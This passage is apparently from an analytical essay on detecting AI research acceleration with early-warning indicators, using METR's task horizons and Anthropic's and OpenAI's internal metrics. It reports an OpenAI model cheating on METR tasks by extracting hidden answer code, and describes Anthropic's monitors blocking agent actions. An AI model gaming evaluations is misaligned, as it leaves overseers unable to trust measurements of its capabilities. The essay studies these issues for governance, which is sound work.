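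They did agree that the data were worth collecting. They marked three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measurements of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

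For the first, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Level 0 means no AI involvement, and level 5 means that AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

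Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A more generous rater could raise the index even if the work stayed the same, so comparisons over time need a consistent rater.

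The levels may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when a researcher stops directing Claude closely and starts supervising it. If many tasks were near that boundary in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of them across it by August.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure how much faster research had become. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise that work, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

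The oversight figures are also hard to interpret. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 decisions that month. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 cases reached a person.

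About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research.

### Other measures of speed inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

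The company also surveyed 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

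In a more objective test, each new model must speed up a program that trains a small AI system, without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test has a fixed goal and a clear score, so it is weak evidence of how well models can do the harder parts of research.

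Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to the upper rungs of the ladder. In the first, its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the person's choice in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview in 64%. The comparison favours the AI because the staff chose moments when the person's decision could have been better, but the change between models is still informative.

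In the second, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

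OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Its next goal, according to Toner and colleagues, is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has also published figures on how productive its staff are, how quickly they run experiments, how much they use coding agents, and how often the agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. The intern claim is hard to compare with Anthropic's 26%, which is the share of actual work that its models lead rather than a description of what a system can do.

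### An outside estimate

From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, mostly by helping researchers and not yet by working alone on the most important parts of model training.

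METR's estimate is well below most of Anthropic's own figures for speed and output:

| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the test program after Claude's changes | About 52 times | The original program |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff estimates of their own output | About 4 times | Working without AI |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

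The baselines differ, but the general pattern is consistent with Amdahl's law, under which making one step much faster speeds up the whole process by less. A government that wanted to act once AI had made research three times as fast would therefore need to specify which measure it would use, because the first three would already have given a signal and METR's central estimate would not.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. The CSET workshop had predicted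 something close to this, although METR had far better access than most outsiders.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several developers have set thresholds for AI research automation in their safety frameworks, the policies that state what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Chan and colleagues describe three of these as they stood in early 2026.

Anthropic bases its threshold on the pace of progress, specifically on compressing two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI bases its threshold on the help that researchers get. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on what a model could do, and recommends high security for models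 that could significantly accelerate AI development.

Of the three thresholds, Google DeepMind's could give the earliest warning, because a model may be able to accelerate research before anyone uses it to do so. But the word "significantly" leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's threshold includes a number, which makes it easier to hold the company to, but it is crossed only after progress has doubled in speed. This makes it more like a measure of present financial stress than like the credit gap.

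METR's estimate shows how hard it would be to apply such a threshold. If research is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, just short of double. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold. The result also depends on the baseline. Todd notes that Epoch AI sees a new, faster trend in its index of AI capabilities from early 2024. If so, METR compared Anthropic with a period that was already fast, and the pace could be well over double the 2018–2024 average, though partly for reasons other than automation.

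The companies set these thresholds themselves, and crossing one leads mainly to more safety and security measures. METR also criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. Someone who waited for full automation might miss the acceleration.

The figures companies publish have no such consequences. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Claude's share of the work could rise from 26% to 60% without obliging Anthropic to do anything. In practice, these figures are used for monitoring, and the triggers in the safety frameworks rest on separate judgements.

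Choosing the level for a trigger would be difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents doubted that anyone could define effective limits for it. One argued that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the danger people fear.

### Triggers that do not measure speed

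Bodkin and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether people still understand the research. Under their proposal, independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and require the staff responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If the staff failed, they would have to stop developing that work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the team's authority to release models and withdraw the affected releases.

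This trigger has a clear test, an outside judge and a definite action. A false alarm would stop one piece of work rather than a whole company, so the auditors could tolerate more false alarms than someone with the power to halt all research. However, the audits detect a loss of understanding, which may happen without acceleration. Progress could also speed up greatly while staff still understood the work well enough to pass. As supporting evidence, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They have not yet shown that audits would reverse this trend inside a company.

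Some proposals would control the pace of research directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable, and requiring them to wait a set time before using a new model in AI research. Like a positive neutral buffer for banks, such a delay would not depend on a timely signal but would have continuing costs.

### What governments could require

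Existing laws provide little of the information a warning system would need. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But Toner and colleagues found that neither this law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did much to reveal how far automation had gone. They add that the EU's AI Act may not cover models a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

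One proposal is to have two levels of disclosure, with detailed figures for the government and more general ones for the public. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect four of the more sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The four are AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the use of computing power, and the capital share of spending.

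Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already shared information informally, and that strict legal reporting rules might make them more guarded. A law could also lock in metrics that later turn out to be poor, as happened when some European countries wrote credit indicators into their rules for bank capital. The politics are also difficult. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, but President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

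A high degree of automation may impress investors now. If a government attached consequences to these figures, such as stopping a company's research, the company would have a reason to understate them. Chan and colleagues therefore want independent organisations to check the figures, or to collect them using a common method.

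## What happens when the signals approach is applied to AI acceleration

Nobody seems to have published a test of the signals approach on AI data, so the calculations below have no earlier results to be compared with. Most of them use METR's task horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has the longest record of the candidate indicators, and because METR has revised it several times, it also helps show how the method copes with revisions.

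### The missing list of events

The method starts from a list of past crises, and AI acceleration has no agreed list. If no acceleration has happened yet, no period in the record preceded one, and cells A and C of the table are both zero. The hit rate is then

$$\frac{A}{A+C}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined, and so is the noise-to-signal ratio, because its denominator is the hit rate. Precision is zero for every rule that has ever given a signal. Only the false-alarm rate still separates one rule from another, and the rule that scores best on it is the one that never gives a signal.

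The best candidate for a first event is the speed-up that METR studied at Anthropic, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's speed-up counts as an event if the threshold is 1.5 times the earlier rate of progress, but not if it is 2 times. The industry as a whole falls short of both thresholds.

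To count as AI acceleration, a speed-up must also have been caused by AI research automation, whereas a currency crisis counts whatever its cause. If METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is right, the 1.9 falls to about 1.7 and the 1.4 to about 1.3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. It also reports that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

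Even people with good access to the evidence are unsure whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" now looked crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

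If everyone accepted October 2025 as the first event, there would be only one event to test against, so an indicator's hit rate by event could only be 100% or zero. Anthropic's automation index starts in February 2026 and OpenAI's figures on its agents' success start in March 2026, so neither could be tested on this event.

### A threshold for a series that keeps rising

Kaminsky and her co-authors set each threshold at a percentile of a country's own history. That works for a series that goes up and down, such as share prices, but the task horizon mostly goes up. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of test tasks and recalculated the horizons of many models. The table lists seven of them in order of release.

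| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Every model in the table after the first, except Claude Opus 4, beat all the earlier ones. A rule that signaled whenever a reading was in the top tenth of past readings would have signaled at five of those six releases. Those signals would show that AI was improving, but not that it was improving faster.

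The obvious fix is to use growth over 12 months, as the currency models did for most of their indicators. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196.5 days for the record since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024, which correspond to yearly growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17. A signal could then mean unusually fast growth, but the record since 2019 contains only about seven 12-month periods that don't overlap, too few to estimate where the top tenth begins.

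Measured growth also depends on the unit. If a task horizon rises from one hour to two and then to four, the second step adds more hours than the first, but each step is one doubling. Most researchers count doublings for the task horizon. An index built from many benchmarks has no natural unit, and if its makers stretched the upper end of the scale, progress would seem to accelerate even though the models were the same.

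A total's growth can also accelerate while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten times, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If two hypothetical companies grow at a constant three and ten times a year, and the faster one starts with 10% of the total, their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third. This shift in shares reproduces a large part of the acceleration Todd found.

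### The sign of the gap depends on the starting date

The other repair is the one Borio and Lowe chose for credit, a gap between the current reading and its trend. To find a model's task horizon, METR has it attempt about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the task horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%.

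GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 182 days later. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5's value with a doubling time of *d*, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of

$$214\times 2^{182/d}\ \text{minutes}$$

METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Measured value compared with the prediction |
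|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.8 hours | 77% above |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 9.4 hours | 28% above |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 14.8 hours | 19% below |

An analyst who started the trend in 2019 would see a large positive gap and might give a signal, while one who started it in 2024 would see progress falling behind. Starting every trend at GPT-5's value is a simplification, since a fitted line would not pass exactly through it. Economists had a similar disagreement over the smoothing parameter for credit, but they could compare how well each value predicted past crises, whereas analysts of AI acceleration have no past events to help them choose a start date.

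The comparison with the fastest trend also mixes corrected and uncorrected figures. On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the 214-minute figure for GPT-5 does not. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the first reported value for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours. That is only 2% below the 14.8 hours predicted by the fastest trend, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

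Metavert also gives METR's newer estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that interval gives predictions of 7.9 to 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6. Even with the starting date settled, the measured value is at the very edge of that range, so an analyst could reasonably call it either normal or fast.

### How far a single reading can move

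In its March analysis, METR tried other reasonable ways of calculating the horizon, some of which change the sign of the gap again. The table below compares several estimates for Opus 4.6 with the three predictions.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Hours | Against 6.8 hours | Against 9.4 hours | Against 14.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 14.5 | Above | Above | Slightly below |
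| After the correction | 12.0 | Above | Above | Below |
| Corrected, and adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 | Above | Below | Below |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7.2 | Above | Below | Below |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 | Below | Below | Below |

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and the drop from 12.0 to 7.2 hours came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. The adjustment for task lengths corrects for METR's rough estimates of how long tasks take people. For tasks without a timed human attempt, METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models, but METR considers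 the size of the adjustment very uncertain. The table keeps GPT-5 at 214 minutes throughout. This should not matter much, because dropping the public tasks usually moves a horizon by 5–10% and errors in task lengths had little effect on models before Opus 4.5.

A slightly better model could get a lower time horizon from METR, which complicates using the horizon as a trigger. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR's analyst recalculated its horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

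When METR changed its tasks in January, past readings changed too. On the old tasks, the horizon grew 16-fold between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, doubling every 159 days. On the new tasks, it grew 59-fold, doubling every 109 days. Anyone who took the faster growth as a signal would have been reacting partly to METR's choice of tasks. METR thinks the new set is an improvement but accepts that it measures a slightly different trend. Revisions to the credit gap came mostly from new observations that tilted the trend line, whereas these came from a change in how the horizon was measured.

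Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If most of the error is shared by all models, it cancels out of the growth rate, which is a good reason to base an indicator on growth rather than on the gap in hours. However, the check did not test the effect of replacing METR's tasks, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It also could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect growth as well.

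### When the model cheats, or the test runs out

The most extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated task horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats the attempts in which it cheated. The three trends from GPT-5 predicted horizons of 11, 20 and 45 hours by late June.

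| Treatment of cheating | Task horizon | 95% interval | Compared with the trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About equal to the slowest |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Well above the fastest |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | | At least six times the fastest |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Financial statistics can mislead too, as South Korea's reserve figures did in 1997 after the central bank had moved the money, but in METR's tests the system being measured found the loopholes itself. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Long tasks matter most for measuring the best models, so cheating most affects the readings that would trigger a warning.

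METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months would pass 16 hours in less than two months. The page also listed three recent models without a horizon, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR says its coverage is not a complete record of the most capable models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since presented METR's newer evaluations, which add much longer tasks. These tasks raise the limit on reliable measurement, but every new set of tasks can also change earlier measurements, as the January set did.

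### Rare events and many indicators

Suppose that someone nevertheless found an AI indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35, as good as the best monthly indicator of banking crises in Reinhart and colleagues' table. If one month in 20 preceded an acceleration, its precision would be

$$\frac{1}{1+0.35\times\dfrac{0.95}{0.05}}=13\%$$

With a 24-month warning window, a base rate of 5% means one event every 40 years. At that base rate, the noise-to-signal ratio would have to be below 0.053 for a signal to be right more often than wrong.

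Economists could count how often banking crises had happened, but nobody knows the base rate for AI acceleration, so people have to guess. The same signal would raise a 1% estimate to 3% and a 30% estimate to 55%. The experts at the CSET workshop would therefore probably disagree about what to do even if they all accepted the same indicator and the same ratio, because most of the difference between their estimates existed before the signal.

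Few events also make it easy to pick a useless indicator. Suppose that all 14 of Chan and colleagues' metrics were worthless and that each had an independent 20% chance of giving a signal before any event. With one event to test them on, the chance that at least one metric would catch it is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or 96%. With two events, the chance that at least one metric would catch both is

$$1-(1-0.2^2)^{14}=44\%$$

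It takes five events to bring the chance of a lucky fit below 1%. Real AI indicators tend to rise together rather than independently, which makes a lucky fit less likely. But when one indicator does fit by luck, several others will too, and an analyst could mistake this for confirmation. The analyst can also choose the start of the trend, the set of tasks and how to treat cheating, and each choice is another chance to find a fit.

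### Two years is a long time for AI

The 24-month warning window suited currencies because economies change slowly and governments need notice. If the AI task horizon doubled every four months, it would double six times in that window, a 64-fold increase. A 12-hour horizon would become 768 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work. Signals at the start and near the end of the window would come from very different systems but would count the same in the table.

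The window also delays finding out which signals were false. A signal can be counted as correct as soon as the event happens, but it can be counted as false only when the window closes without one, so a false alarm from February 2026 would not be identified until February 2028. A modeller choosing thresholds in November 2026 could use readings only up to November 2024, which leaves just the two versions of GPT-4 from the table of seven models above. Berg and Pattillo lost two years of data in the same way, but Thailand's economy changed much less between 1995 and 1997 than AI models did between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

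A six-month window would help with both problems, but an event would be less likely to fall within it. With one event every 40 years, the base rate would be 1.25%, and the same indicator's precision would drop from 13% to about 3.5% unless it became much more accurate at short range. Six months is also less notice than banks get to raise their capital, and a legislature probably couldn't do much in that time unless it had agreed on the response beforehand.

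People may react to a warning, too. If a signal led companies to pause and no acceleration followed, the table would record a false alarm. This is plausible, since Anthropic's chief executive has already called for a slowdown. A warning could also bring the event closer. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. An indicator that showed competitors which kind of automation worked might also help them speed up.

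### Watching the research itself

All of these problems come from treating AI acceleration the way economists treated financial crises, as something to predict from the outside by counting past events. Economists had little choice, because they can't start a banking crisis to test a theory. An AI company can watch its own research as it happens and run experiments on it, so it may not need a long list of past cases.

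OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Breaking down the results this way helps identify the bottlenecks, which by Amdahl's law limit how much faster the whole process can get.

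Applying METR's curve to these shares gives a rough task horizon for real work. If tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trends, but the level is far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The comparison is loose because the models are different and the March figure lies well below the range of the two groups.

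It does fit Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which draws on the companies' own data. He thinks that benchmarks with clean, checkable tasks badly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The curve above also rises slowly at 80%, from about 13 minutes in March to about 16 in October, though both values are far below the range of the two groups.

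METR's newer tests also suggest that judgement is where models are weak. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If judgement is the bottleneck, an indicator built on coding tasks could rise sharply for years before research sped up much. It could also fail to show when the bottleneck went away.

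OpenAI's figures on agent use illustrate the first possibility. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that agents' work per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. On OpenAI's version of Epoch's index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agent work therefore rose 11-fold while progress became about 17% faster, and the real speedup may be smaller because the two estimates come from different versions of the index. Staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models.

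Measurements made inside a company can also be poor. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report was little help in judging the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

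An experiment would be better. A company could give its newest model to a random half of its research teams, leave the others with the previous one for three months, and compare how long the teams took to reach goals set in advance. It would not have to wait for an acceleration to happen first. But the teams share computing power, so if the faster teams used more of it, the slower ones would wait longer, and the difference between them would overstate the gain for the company as a whole.

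Such an experiment also measures the present, but a warning has to predict the future. METR (2026) considered both when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the model was in development, and whether using the finished model would do so now. Answering the second question requires only a modest prediction, because the system already exists. I think this is the most convincing reason to expect AI warnings to do better than the early currency models, as long as someone outside the company can see the evidence.

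Outsiders mostly can't apply the signals approach to AI acceleration because they lack data on unreleased models. thezvi writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a jump with Claude Mythos but no other change in pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of this kind, which would help governments that lack METR's access to unreleased models.

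### Smaller accelerations as test events

Past speed-ups much smaller than the feared one could also fill the empty list of events. Epoch AI dates one to April 2024, and METR's assessment suggests another at Anthropic from October 2025. Researchers could define an event as, for example, a year in which the best score on Epoch's index rises at least 1.5 times as fast as in the previous two years. They would apply this definition to the whole record before looking at any indicator. They would then set thresholds on the first event and test them on later ones, using only figures that were public at the time. The indicators should also have to beat a simple forecast that next year's pace will equal last year's.

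With a 24-month window before each event, the test would have almost no calm readings on which to count false alarms, the reverse of the problem with an empty list of events. The two windows, April 2022 to March 2024 and October 2023 to September 2025, overlap and together cover 42 months, and METR has horizons for only a few models from before 2023. A six-month window would be better, but it would still leave only one calm stretch between the events, the year from April 2024 to March 2025.

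A bigger problem is that AI research automation can hardly have caused the first event, the speed-up in April 2024, because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its software before February 2025. A good indicator of automation should have given no signal before that event, but the test would count this as a miss. An indicator of something else, such as spending on computing power, might give a signal before both events but be useless for detecting automation. The designer would first have to sort past speed-ups by cause. In the one case where METR tried this, it had unusual access and could still offer only a guess.

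Small speed-ups may also be a poor guide to a large one. In the scenario that worries people most, each improvement speeds up the next, and a record of speed-ups that levelled off contains no example of that. Kaminsky, by contrast, could argue that the Asian crises resembled earlier ones in Latin America. The test would still be worth running to filter out poor indicators, since one that signals in every calm month is unlikely to be useful.
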